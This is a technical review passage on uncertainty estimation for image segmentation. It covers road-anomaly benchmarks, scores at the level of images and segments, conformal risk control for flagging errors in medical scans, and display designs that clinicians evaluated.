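With A left out, one predicted patch covering two neighbouring obstacles can count as finding both. An object is found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region is a false alarm if the share of it lying on real objects is at or below that threshold. The final score averages F1 over 11 thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

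Every standard uncertainty method did poorly in the first results on the obstacle track. The misses and false alarms below are for the most lenient threshold, 0.25.

| Method | Average precision (pixels) | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False alarms | Mean F1 (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 15.7% | 255 | 1,494 | 6.9% |
| Dropout | 3.7% | 351 | 2,782 | 1.0% |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 335 | 3,758 | 1.3% |
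| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 136 | 151 | 54.2% |

Dropout and the ensemble did worse than the plain network's softmax. On the anomaly track, though, dropout was about level with softmax, at 28.9 per cent against 28.0. The ensemble scored 17.7 per cent, and a random map would score about 14. Kahl and colleagues had found ensembles reliable for picking out whole images unlike the training data, but this ensemble could not reliably find an unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary scene.

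Maximised entropy did far better but still missed about a third of the obstacles. Its best per-pixel F1 was 79.6 per cent, compared with 54.2 per cent per object.

### Training with foreign objects

Maximised entropy gives the network examples of things that belong to no class. The developer takes objects from another image collection, often by pasting them into road scenes, and trains the network to be undecided about them. Ordinary pixels keep the usual loss, and each foreign pixel contributes

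−(1/C) Σ ln p(c), with the sum running over all C classes.

This is lowest when every class has the same probability. With 19 classes, each probability is then 0.053 and the entropy is 2.94, the maximum, so the object stands out on an ordinary entropy map.

The network may learn what foreign objects look like and not what makes an object out of place. In *LARAD*, Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) point out that a traffic cone looks the same at the roadside and in the lane, but is dangerous only in the lane. They cut background objects out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto roads in the same dataset, then manually removed implausible results, such as floating objects. This gave them more than 6,000 training images in which the objects' texture was familiar and only their position was wrong.

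LARAD leaves the original segmentation network unchanged and adds a small branch that outlines anomalies. The branch searches only patches where the original network's highest class probability is below 0.9. If that probability is above 0.9 across a whole object, the branch will probably miss the object.

### BRAVO and regions that no mask covers

The BRAVO challenge tests models on both unknown objects and changed scenes. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes its six sets of images. Of the two real sets, one shows fog, night, rain and snow, and the other comes from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The other four sets are Cityscapes images altered to include raindrops on the lens, light flares, inserted objects, or random backgrounds in place of the road and pavement.

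One score covers accuracy, calibration and error detection on familiar classes, and another covers the detection of unknown objects. The overall index is their harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance. An entry with scores of 66.3 and 22.5 got 33.6, although its ordinary average would have been 44.4. The two scores were uncorrelated across the submissions.

The winning BRAVO entry, which joined DINOv2 to a single linear layer and was trained only on Cityscapes, scored 77.9. The best entry in the track that allowed several training datasets scored 62.6. Smith and Ferrie did not find DINOv2 as dominant. They attribute this to the lack of variety in their training images, because a smaller DINOv2 easily beat ResNet50 on the more varied ADE20K dataset. That explanation is incomplete, since the BRAVO winner was also trained on Cityscapes.

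The winning team also tried a Mask2Former decoder. Unlike softmax probabilities, its mask values at a pixel do not have to add up to one. On a mattress in the road, the road mask might have a value of 0.05 and every other mask a lower one. The highest class score is then at most 0.05, so the uncertainty, defined as one minus that score, is at least 0.95. Several methods use this idea, including RbA ("rejected by all").

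With the same large DINOv2 model underneath, the two decoders compared as follows.

| | Linear layer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|
| Mean IoU, familiar classes | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| Average precision, unknown objects | 74.3% | 84.1% |
| FPR95, unknown objects | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Average precision, wrong labels on familiar classes | 39.3% | 23.2% |

The masks made unknown objects easier to find but made ordinary errors, such as a car labelled as a bus, harder to find. Choosing the decoder by its score on unknown objects would therefore have made the map worse at marking ordinary errors, so a developer who wants one map to show both has to test both.

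A mask decoder alone does not ensure that a network detects unknown objects well. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) introduced EoMT, a simplified mask-based network, which had an average precision of 89.7 per cent on BRAVO's unknown objects. Two networks with Mask2Former decoders scored 68.7 and 56.8 per cent. Masks also fail to reveal an unknown object, such as a tiger, if the "person" mask covers it confidently.

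UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same six image sets and added a track for models trained only on synthetic data.

### The best scores in 2025 and 2026

Mu and colleagues compare LARAD with earlier methods in the table below. Each cell gives average precision, then FPR95, both in per cent. UNO and RbA both build on Mask2Former. PixOOD scores each pixel against the training data for its predicted class.

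| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 90.9 / 11.6 | 91.8 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 6.3 |
| UNO | 96.3 / 2.0 | 93.2 / 0.2 | 74.8 / 2.7 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 / 4.9 | 95.3 / 0.07 | not given |
| PixOOD | 68.9 / 54.3 | 88.9 / 0.3 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| LARAD | 96.6 / 2.5 | 90.6 / 0.07 | 77.8 / 11.6 |

Average precision on the anomaly track has risen from 28 per cent for softmax in 2021 to almost 97 per cent. Results on Lost & Found have also improved greatly since 2019, but that comparison is less exact because Mu and colleagues list Lost & Found as a public test set, not one with withheld labels.

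No method leads on every benchmark. PixOOD is far ahead on Lost & Found but far behind on the anomaly track. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's weaker result on Lost & Found to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles. These are also the obstacles a driver is most likely to overlook.

A method with a low FPR95 can still falsely mark many pixels. In a two-megapixel image from the anomaly track, an FPR95 of 2.5 per cent means that about 41,000 ordinary pixels are marked. On the obstacle track, where only the road counts, an FPR95 of 0.07 per cent means about 550 pixels, nearly twice the area of the far crate.

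Scores per object remain lower than scores per pixel. Mask2Anomaly, another mask-based method, has an average precision of 93.3 per cent on the obstacle track, but *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives its F1 per object as 69.8 per cent. The two measures differ in more than whether they count pixels or objects, but a developer who looked only at average precision would think the problem nearly solved.

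The test sets are also small and fairly uniform. The anomaly track has only 100 images, and Chan and colleagues warn against treating a good result as a safety guarantee. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) proposes a benchmark, ComsAmy, with more varied weather, driving situations and objects.

### Learning from unlabelled images of a new area

When the whole scene changes, a developer can often drive through the new area and record it, even if labelling the images would cost too much. Williams and colleagues use such recordings in a method called γ-SSL. It starts with labelled Cityscapes images, from which it computes an average feature vector, or prototype, for each class. Training on the unlabelled images then repeats three steps:

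1. Crop and recolour an image to make two versions, label both, and record which pixels get the same label in each.
2. Set a threshold γ so that the share of certain pixels equals the share that agreed. If 70 per cent agreed, the 70 per cent of pixels most similar to their nearest prototype count as certain.
3. Adjust the network to increase agreement among the certain pixels, and leave the uncertain ones alone.

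The method uses agreement as a proxy for accuracy, but without further constraints, the network reached near-perfect agreement by moving all the features onto a few prototypes, mostly the wrong ones. The researchers therefore added losses that keep the features spread out. At test time the network needs one pass, and a pixel counts as uncertain if its similarity to every prototype is below γ.

They tested it on more than 700 labelled images from the SAX project, recorded in London, the New Forest in southern England, and the Scottish Highlands. A network trained only on Cityscapes labelled 57, 54 and 39 per cent of pixels correctly in the three areas respectively. Any label on an object outside the Cityscapes classes, such as a horse or a loch, counted as wrong. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones.

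| Method | London | New Forest | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble of 5, predictive entropy | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.725 |
| γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 |
| γ-SSL, trained on London first | – | 0.880 | 0.859 |

In Scotland, γ-SSL got most of its advantage from using London as an intermediate step. The paper's headline AUROC gain of 10.7 per cent for Scotland compares the two versions of γ-SSL. The gain over the best dropout result, 0.735, is 17 per cent.

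Even with the better version, an operator would see much of an image from Scotland marked as uncertain. At the threshold that matched certainty to correctness for the most pixels, 43 per cent of pixels were correct and certain, and 35 per cent were wrong and uncertain. The remaining 22 per cent were either wrong but certain or correct but uncertain.

More varied labelled data reduced the need for γ-SSL. When the researchers replaced Cityscapes with labelled images from Berkeley DeepDrive, an American driving dataset, an ensemble of ten reached 0.866 in Scotland, slightly above γ-SSL trained on London first, which reached 0.855. γ-SSL still scored higher in London and the New Forest. It also needs a separate model for each area, trained on recordings from that area, so it cannot prepare a model in this way for a road that nobody has recorded.

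## Turning the map into flags, scores and thresholds

An uncertainty map of a two-megapixel street image holds two million numbers. A braking system needs a single yes or no, a hospital needs a list of scans to check, and clinicians tend to prefer a plain flag to a graded map. The choice of rule for turning the numbers into an action can matter as much as the method that produced the map. In the study of retinal photographs, Maganti applied several rules to the same dropout maps. One rule passed 33.4 per cent of the pixels to a human and lowered the error rate among the rest by 26.5 per cent, while another passed on only 10.9 per cent and lowered it by 48.8 per cent.

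### Averages over the image and over regions

The usual score for a whole image is the mean uncertainty of its pixels. Since uncertainty collects along outlines, this mean grows with the size of the object. For example, a 256 by 256 pixel image might contain one round lesion, with an entropy of 0.5 in a three-pixel band along its edge and zero elsewhere. If the lesion has a radius of 20 pixels, the band covers about 377 pixels and the mean is 0.0029. With a radius of 60 pixels, the mean is 0.0086. A cutoff between the two would flag only the large lesion for review, although the entropy along both edges is the same.

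The mean also ignores how the uncertainty is arranged. Here are two images of 16 pixels each.

| Row | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| **Mean of the image** | **0.20** | **0.15** |
| **Highest mean of any 2 × 2 patch** | **0.20** | **0.60** |

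A reviewer with time for one image would open A under the first rule and B under the second. A could be a hazy photograph that the model labelled correctly throughout, and B could contain a crate, a type of object absent from the training data. The patch rule would then be better, but it would be worse if the reviewer wanted to catch a dirty lens.

Other simple rules also have faults, which *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. Averaging the most uncertain quarter of the pixels gives B a score of 0.60, but adding 16 blank background pixels halves it to 0.30. Averaging only the pixels above a fixed cutoff can lower the score when uncertainty rises everywhere. If four pixels are at 0.80, twelve are at 0.45 and the cutoff is 0.5, the score is 0.80. Adding 0.1 to every pixel lifts the other twelve over the cutoff, and the score drops to 0.64.

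Averaging over the predicted object removes the influence of the background. For CT and MRI scans, *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) computes one mean inside each predicted structure and another in a band along its boundary to find structures with a Dice below 0.7. But if the network labels the four central pixels of image B as background, there is no object to average over. *IMPACT-Seg* had to leave out the structures that its networks missed entirely and count them separately as undetectable failures.

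One partial remedy is to use a larger region. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) pools uncertainty over the union of the predicted outlines plus a one-voxel margin, so a structure missing from one prediction still gets a score if another prediction contains it. The study chose its cutoff for failed segmentations on 30 per cent of the cases and tested it on the other 70 per cent.

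### Scores that use the pattern of the uncertainty

Guarino and colleagues compared these rules in ten scenarios, including lung scans, tissue slides, street scenes and drone photographs of maize. Each scenario included images that were familiar to the network and images that were not. The researchers tested how well each rule distinguished the two groups, and how well it ranked images so that discarding the most uncertain ones removed the worst segmentations. They scored the rankings with risk-coverage curves.

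They also proposed scores for the spatial pattern of the uncertainty. Each score is the share of the total uncertainty that lies where a sliding window finds a certain structure, such as clusters, edges or strong local variation. For a network trained on video-game streets, the edge score clearly separated game images from real ones, because the uncertainty on real streets was blurrier.

Their last proposal combines many scores. It treats the scores of one map as a point, fits a probability density p to the points from familiar images, and uses −ln p as the final score. Any unusual map scores high, including an unusually blank one. This may be why the combined score helped filter out failures on tissue slides, where the network was often confidently wrong.

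The image mean was close to chance at recognising unfamiliar images in six of the ten scenarios, and it ranked lowest at finding bad segmentations. One of its successes was on malignant lung nodules, which were larger than the nodules in the training data, so the size effect happened to help. The combined score and averages over the predicted classes were best at recognising unfamiliar images. The best rule for finding bad segmentations averaged the N most uncertain pixels, where N was the number of pixels the model had labelled foreground.

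No rule performed best on every task. The average of values above a fixed cutoff ranked last on the first task but did well on the second. The combined score failed to separate tissue slides from different medical centres, although some of its component scores did so on their own. The combined score also requires a large, representative set of familiar images.

### A second model that predicts quality

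A developer can also train a second model to judge the segmentation. In *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained a second network to predict the IoU from the image, the predicted mask and the uncertainty map. On photographs of skin lesions, they counted an IoU below 0.7 as a failure. The second network separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 79.8 per cent without an uncertainty map, 88.4 per cent with a map of the highest softmax probability, and 88.1 per cent with a dropout map. The 20 dropout passes therefore gave no improvement over the softmax map.

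One value per image is too coarse for street scenes, because each contains dozens of cars, signs and people. In *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation* (2019), Rottmann and Schubert rated each segment, meaning each connected patch of one predicted class. They ran a network on 16 nested crops of each Cityscapes validation image and merged the results. For every segment they computed 61 numbers, including mean uncertainty inside and along the boundary, area, position and average class probabilities. One model used these numbers to predict whether the segment was false, meaning that it overlapped no real object of its class (IoU = 0), and another used them to predict its IoU.

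Of the 38,811 segments in the test, 37 per cent were false, so calling every segment real would have been right for 62.75 per cent of them. The best version classified 81.93 per cent of segments correctly, with an AUROC of 89.89 per cent, and explained 84.77 per cent of the variance in IoU.

Much of this came from geometry. With linear models, measures of segment size alone reached an AUROC of 84.4 per cent, entropy alone 85.4, and all 61 measures together 87.4. False segments are often small or ragged, so the ratio of area to boundary length is enough to identify many of them. Uncertainty helped more in predicting IoU, where size alone explained 68 per cent of the variance and the full set 82 per cent. Any new segment-level score should be compared with segment size, which is trivial to compute. The method also rates only predicted segments, so a pedestrian labelled as road has no separate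 segment to rate.

A segmentation network makes few mistakes on its own training images, so those images provide few realistic examples for training a second model to predict errors. In *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026) used five-fold cross-validation to collect each network's errors on images it had not seen. They then trained a further network on these errors to predict the risk of error at every pixel. When a tenth of each skin image was flagged, the risk map identified 53 per cent of the errors more than five pixels from the predicted outline, compared with 21 per cent for entropy.

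### Deferring uncertain pixels

Maganti's April 2026 paper treats the estimate and the decision as two separate stages and varies both. The first stage produced an uncertainty map by dropout or by augmentation. The second stage chose the pixels to defer to a human, using one of three rules:

- The global rule defers every pixel above one fixed cutoff, chosen on validation images.
- The adaptive rule defers the same share of every image, here the most uncertain quarter.
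- The confidence-aware rule applies a cutoff to s = u(1 − c), where u is the uncertainty and c = 2|p − 0.5| is the confidence for a vessel probability p.

With u = 0.04, a pixel with p = 0.55 has c = 0.10 and s = 0.036, while one with p = 0.90 has c = 0.80 and s = 0.008. The first pixel therefore goes to the human well before the second.

The main test used the 20 test images of DRIVE. The last column below is calculated from the two before it. If the rule defers a fraction d of the pixels and the error rate among the rest falls by a fraction r, it has deferred 1 − (1 − d)(1 − r) of all wrong pixels.

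| Source of the map | Rule | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate | Wrong pixels deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Global | 33.4% | 26.5% | 51% |
| Dropout | Adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% | 57% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 48.8% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Global | 13.2% | 55.1% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Adaptive | 25.0% | 79.5% | 85% |
| Augmentation | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 55.1% | 61% |

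The choice of rule made a large difference for dropout. With augmentation, the global and confidence-aware rules performed almost equally, and the adaptive rule did better mostly because it deferred twice as many pixels. When Maganti fixed the share of deferred pixels at 20 per cent, the adaptive rule lowered the error rate by 61.3 per cent and the confidence-aware rule by 60.7 per cent. The largest reduction in that experiment was 75.4 per cent, with 30 per cent of pixels deferred. This is inconsistent with the headline figure of 79.5 per cent with 25 per cent deferred, so the headline figure is probably somewhat too high.

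Even in the best row, about four in five deferred pixels were correctly labeled. The deferred pixels were also scattered along vessel edges, and Guarino and colleagues point out that a specialist who receives rejected fragments has to review the image anyway. Maganti didn't test the rules on clinicians.

In a separate run, slight artificial noise and blur reduced the adaptive rule's benefit from 45.6 to 7.9 per cent. On real photographs from two other collections, AUROC for finding wrong pixels was only slightly lower than on DRIVE, at 0.846 on STARE and 0.835 on CHASE_DB1 compared with 0.850. Maganti recommends checking AUROC on a few labelled local images and flagging whole images instead of pixels if it falls below about 0.70.

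### Accepting or reviewing whole scans

A radiotherapy department usually decides about a whole scan, and a score per scan can either put the work in order or let some scans skip review. The second use needs a cutoff that somebody can defend. In 2026 Rimez, Lee and Barragan-Montero, in *Towards meaningful evaluation of uncertainty-aware segmentation workflows for medical applications*, proposed starting from two clinical choices: the lowest acceptable Dice, Q, and the tolerated risk, R. For a certainty cutoff t they define

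gain(t) = P(certainty ≥ t and Dice ≥ Q)

risk(t) = P(certainty ≥ t and Dice < Q)

and choose the cutoff with the largest gain whose risk stays within R. Certainty here is the average Dice between the combined segmentation and the individual samples, so the method never averages a map at all.

In the paper's abdominal CT example, with Q = 0.7 and R = 5 per cent, at least 27 per cent of scans would skip review with a good segmentation, at a confidence level of 95 per cent. The paper's formula defines the risk as a share of all scans, although its text describes it as fewer than 5 per cent of automated segmentations being poor. If 27 per cent of all scans skip review with a good segmentation and 5 per cent skip it with a poor one, then 16 per cent of the unchecked segmentations are poor. The confidence calculation covers the gain and the average Dice of the good segmentations but not the risk,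 so the true risk could exceed 5 per cent if a small test set underestimated it by chance.

Across four datasets, the approach showed differences that average Dice did not quantify. With the risk R set at 3 per cent and Q at 0.7, more than half of the brain tumour scans could skip review. For pancreatic tumours, the share of good segmentations that could skip review was no higher than the permitted risk under most methods. Raising Q to 0.8 cut the share for brain tumours to 40 per cent or less, and the ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with Q and R.

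### Conformal risk control, step by step

A cutoff that worked on the test images may have worked by chance. Conformal risk control corrects for this and gives a guarantee that holds for any network, however poor its uncertainty map. The following procedure limits the share of errors that go unflagged.

1. Fix the network, the uncertainty map and a list of candidate cutoffs.
2. Collect n labelled images that played no part in the first step, keeping only those with at least one wrong pixel.
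3. For each cutoff, flag the pixels above it and compute each image's loss L, the share of its wrong pixels that remain unflagged.
4. Choose the highest cutoff for which (Σ L + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ, where δ is the target. If none qualifies, flag everything.

Suppose there are nine images and the target is 0.20.

| Cutoff | Loss in images 1 to 9 | Sum | Plain mean | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
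| 0.5 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.50, 0.30, 0.90 | 3.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.25, 0.10, 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0, 0.05, 0, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0, 0, 0.05, 0, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The plain mean would allow a cutoff of 0.4, but the corrected value requires 0.3. The added 1 stands for a tenth image in which every error goes unflagged. Its influence shrinks as n grows, but it also sets a minimum sample size. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) derives that n must be at least 1/δ − 1, which is 4 images for a target δ of 20 per cent, 9 for 10 per cent and 19 for 5 per cent. With only the minimum number of images, the cutoff must flag every error in the sample.

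The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new image with errors is at most δ. This expectation is an average over both the calibration images and the new image, so the guarantee doesn't limit the loss on a particular image or the average loss for a particular calibration set. At the chosen cutoff, half of the errors in image 9 remain unflagged. When Paul and colleagues split their images at random 500 times, the average loss for errors far from the outline exceeded the 20 per cent target in over 40 per cent of the splits, which is consistent with the guarantee.

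It also doesn't limit how much the operator has to check, since flagging every pixel always meets the target. In Paul and colleagues' main experiment on skin images, the flags covered 11.4 per cent of the image at a target of 20 per cent and 18.9 per cent at a target of 10 per cent. A weak map gives the operator more to check. When a very simple version replaced their learned risk map, the flags still met the target, but the flagged area rose from 11.4 to 17.8 per cent.

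A method can meet an overall target and still miss the errors that matter most. With one cutoff for the whole image, Paul and colleagues met the target by flagging most errors near the outline, where errors are plentiful. Of the errors more than five pixels from the outline, 32 per cent went unflagged on skin images and 36 per cent on breast ultrasound. Separate cutoffs for pixels near the outline and those farther away reduced these figures to 19 and 21 per cent, but increased the flagged area from 9.8 to 11.4 per cent on skin and from 15.1 to 20.0 per cent on ultrasound. Some confident errors still went unflagged. In one ultrasound image, the network found no lesion, the risk map was faint where the lesion lay, and the separate cutoffs flagged only part of it.

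The same procedure can change the mask itself. Lowering the probability threshold enlarges a predicted tumour until the missed share is small enough, but this adds false positives. In *Conformal Risk Training* (2025), fine-tuning the network to account for this guarantee cut the false-positive rate by 23 to 42 per cent on average. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) instead shrinks the mask of a bowel polyp until the share of false positives in it stays below a tolerance with high probability.

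### Where the guarantee stops

The proof requires a loss that never rises as more pixels are flagged. The share of errors left unflagged meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted pixels can rise. If 5 of 100 accepted pixels are wrong and a stricter cutoff flags 20 of the correct ones, the error rate rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent.

*Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding*, a 2026 pipeline for street scenes, aims to control this second quantity. It fine-tunes a network with evidential learning. For each predicted class, it then sets the largest aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty cutoffs that keep the error rate among accepted calibration pixels within the target, without correcting for sample size. A pixel that fails either cutoff is marked "uncertain" instead of keeping its label. The error rate is calculated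 over individual pixels, but neighbouring pixels in a frame tend to be wrong together, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent pixels would.

The researchers tested three networks on video from bicycles in Lisbon, with the classes path, obstacle and background. At a target of 1 per cent, the reported error rates for DINOv2 were 0.5 per cent on accepted path pixels and 37 per cent on accepted obstacle pixels. For SegFormer they were 98 per cent on path and 0.6 per cent on obstacles. The 37 and 98 per cent figures are too high to be error rates among pixels with those labels, because only 16 per cent of DINOv2's obstacle labels and 7 per cent of SegFormer's path labels were wrong before any filtering. The study may have counted errors differently from its own formula. Either way, its results do not show that the accepted labels met the target, even on familiar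 streets.

Conformal risk control proper also assumes that the calibration images and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. In the nine-image example, the first eight images have an average loss of 0.05 at the chosen cutoff, and image 9 has a loss of 0.50. If half of the images at another hospital resemble image 9 and the rest resemble the first eight, the average loss there is 0.275, well above the target. The calculation would not detect this because it uses no images from that hospital.

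Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) measured such a failure in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*. They set a threshold for each of 12 organs so that the network would miss at most 10 per cent of the organ's voxels on average. They used a stricter variant of the method, which keeps to the limit for at least 90 per cent of calibration sets. On scans from another collection, many of them from patients after surgery, the missed share exceeded the limit for seven organs. For the duodenum it rose from 6 to 30 per cent. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit did so only because their threshold was zero, which labels every voxel in the scan as that organ.

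Recalibrating on local images restores the guarantee for that site. On skin photographs from another source, Paul and colleagues' original cutoffs left 26 per cent of the distant errors unflagged. New cutoffs from 100 local images reduced this to 19 per cent on average, but increased the flagged share of the image from 13.9 to 16.2 per cent.

Adhikary and colleagues needed 10 to 15 local scans with conformal risk control, or 25 with the best stricter method, to obtain usable thresholds for six organs, including the liver and kidneys. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, however. When both methods had 25 scans, it kept the average within the limit but exceeded the limit in up to 17.4 per cent of individual scans, depending on the organ, compared with at most 1 per cent for the stricter method. For the other six organs, including the pancreas and duodenum, the stricter method met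 the limit with 25 scans only by marking so much surrounding tissue that less than 1 per cent of the marked voxels belonged to the organ.

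## Designing the display

A cutoff determines which voxels deserve attention, but the clinician sees only what the software draws. It can show the same numbers as a red haze over the scan, a coloured line or a single green light. The main studies of these displays asked people to rate, sort or discuss them. They didn't measure whether people found more of the model's errors, and people can like a display and still miss errors when using it.

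The choices can be compared using an invented example in which ten networks have labelled one scan slice through a throat tumour, and their combined label is correct everywhere. The uncertainty at each pixel ranges from 0 to 0.5 and is the standard deviation of the tumour probability across the networks.

| Part of the slice | Average tumour probability | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the tumour | 0.98 | 0.01 |
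| Outline of the tumour | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Tonsil on the other side | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 |

The uncertain outline is the usual boundary effect. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* shows the same effect around an accurate segmentation. The tonsil is taken from Ziegfeld's master's thesis, *Designing a User Interface for Semi-Automatic Tumor Segmentation* (2022), which describes a model that mistook normal activity in a tonsil for a small second tumour. In the example, the networks rate the tonsil as only slightly more likely to be tumour than not.

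### Overlay or separate view

An overlay shows the uncertainty where it applies, but a tint along a tumour's outline also covers the grey levels that a clinician needs to judge the outline. A separate view leaves the scan clear, but the clinician must then find the same spot in two pictures.

Ziegfeld ran into this problem while designing an interface for radiation oncologists in Groningen. The clinicians liked a solid coloured map but pointed out that it hid the tumour. Ziegfeld therefore drew semi-transparent coloured contours on the main scan and moved the complete map to a smaller view beside it. The contours ran just outside the predicted tumour to avoid covering it. In the smaller view, where nobody had to draw, six of nine testers preferred solid colour, two preferred outlines and one wanted both. One tester asked for the mouse pointer to appear at the matching position on every scan,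 which would make a separate view easier to use.

Another option is to let operators adjust the uncertainty map's transparency. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) let oncologists blend the map with the MRI scan in any proportion.

Overlays get harder to read when the labels already use colour. *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models for Brain Tumor Unified Model* (2025) gives 53 normal brain regions their own colours and shows the tumour in yellow, with a red tint that grows stronger with uncertainty. A moderately uncertain part of the tumour should look orange, and a viewer has to know that orange does not mark another brain region.

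Drivers have more reason to want an overlay, because they can't study a second picture while watching the road. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving*, therefore drew marks onto the driver's view of the road. Earlier designs had put the information in the instrument cluster, so drivers had to keep looking down.

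An overlay obscures too much if clinicians keep switching it off to see the scan, and a separate view isn't working if they stop looking at it or lose their place when moving between images.

### Graded colour or a two-way mark

Graded colour shows that the tonsil is more uncertain than the outline. A binary mark shows only which parts exceed a cutoff, so what it shows depends on the cutoff chosen. At 0.03 it marks the outline and the tonsil, at 0.05 only the tonsil, and at 0.10 nothing.

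In *Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy*, Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues (2024) asked radiation oncologists and radiation therapists which display they would want. The participants worked at four institutions in the Netherlands and Belgium that already used automatic contours, but most had not come across uncertainty estimation before.

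The researchers showed them ten options. For the whole structure there was a green or red light, or a percentage on a thermometer, and the same two designs came in a version for each slice. The predicted contour could be in two colours or in graded colour. A map that included the surrounding tissue could be thresholded or graded. The last two options added lines of equal radiation dose to a light for each slice and to a graded map. Participants scored each option from 0 to 5, and these were the four highest and three lowest means:

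| Display | Mean overall score |
|---|---|
| Contour in green and red | 3.87 |
| Green or red light for the whole structure | 3.23 |
| Contour in graded colour | 3.20 |
| Graded map including the surroundings | 3.11 |
| Light for each slice, with dose lines | 1.79 |
| Percentage for each slice | 1.77 |
| Percentage for the whole structure | 1.73 |

Many clinicians said they had a "binary mind" and that percentages left too much room for interpretation. If they had to use percentages, they wanted an agreed value above which to trust the model, which would in effect turn the percentages into a two-way mark. They also expected graded displays to need more training. One centre preferred graded displays but also wanted an agreed cutoff.

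The graded contour did almost twice as well as the percentages, though, so the scores don't show a general dislike of grading. The contour probably did better because it shows where to look. A clinician who sees a figure of 16 per cent for a whole tumour can't tell where the problem is or whether to act.

Discussions at several institutions led to a combined display that first shows one light for the whole structure, then voxel detail if the light is red. A green light could save a clinician from reviewing the structure, whereas a light for each slice still requires a look at every slice. Some participants also wanted the light to stay green when an uncertain edge would not affect the radiation dose. That could save work, but green would then mean "no need to edit" and would no longer show that the model was confident.

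The text reports 16 participants, ten oncologists and six therapists, but the table of participants lists 19, with nine therapists. Either number is small, some people gave only scores of 0 or 5, and some discussed the options with one another while scoring, so the differences between second, third and fourth place mean little. The two-colour contour has a larger lead, but the scores only measure opinion. Participants judged from pictures and descriptions how much time they would save, without correcting any scans. The colours were arbitrary examples that participants did not evaluate, so the result does not support using red and green, which many colour-blind people find hard to tell apart.

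A badly chosen cutoff is easy to notice in use because it marks nearly every case or almost none. With graded colour, the warning sign is that colleagues disagree about whether the same map calls for a review.

### The whole area or only the contour

A coloured contour leaves most of the scan visible and suits the clinician's task, which is often to move a line. But it can show uncertainty only where the model has drawn a line, and in the example there is none around the tonsil. With a cutoff of 0.05, the tonsil would turn the light for the whole slice red, but the clinician would find a contour that was green all the way round. The tonsil has no tumour in this example, so the clinician would only lose time. If it did contain a second tumour, the contour would still give no sign of it, while an area map would show a patch there.

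A display can show uncertainty about a boundary as a band between two lines. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review, warns that a single outline can hide real ambiguity and bias the person checking it. It describes a system that used Monte Carlo dropout to draw 95 per cent confidence bands around the area to irradiate after prostate surgery, where the scan shows no visible target. A clinician can see from the band's width roughly how far the line might move, in millimetres on the scan, which a colour can't show.

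Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Confidence Contours*, had annotators draw both lines themselves. The inner contour encloses everything the annotator is confident belongs to the object, and the outer contour adds whatever might belong to it. Thirty biology students outlined lung nodules with two contours and with the usual single outline. Drawing two contours took 44 seconds per image, less than twice the 27 seconds for a single outline. The researchers also trained 144 network configurations on each kind of label and found no significant difference in how well the networks learned them.

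The students agreed more closely on the inner contour than on an ordinary outline. On the lung scans, their outer contours varied as much as their ordinary outlines, so an operator shouldn't treat the outer line as a firm limit on where the nodule could end.

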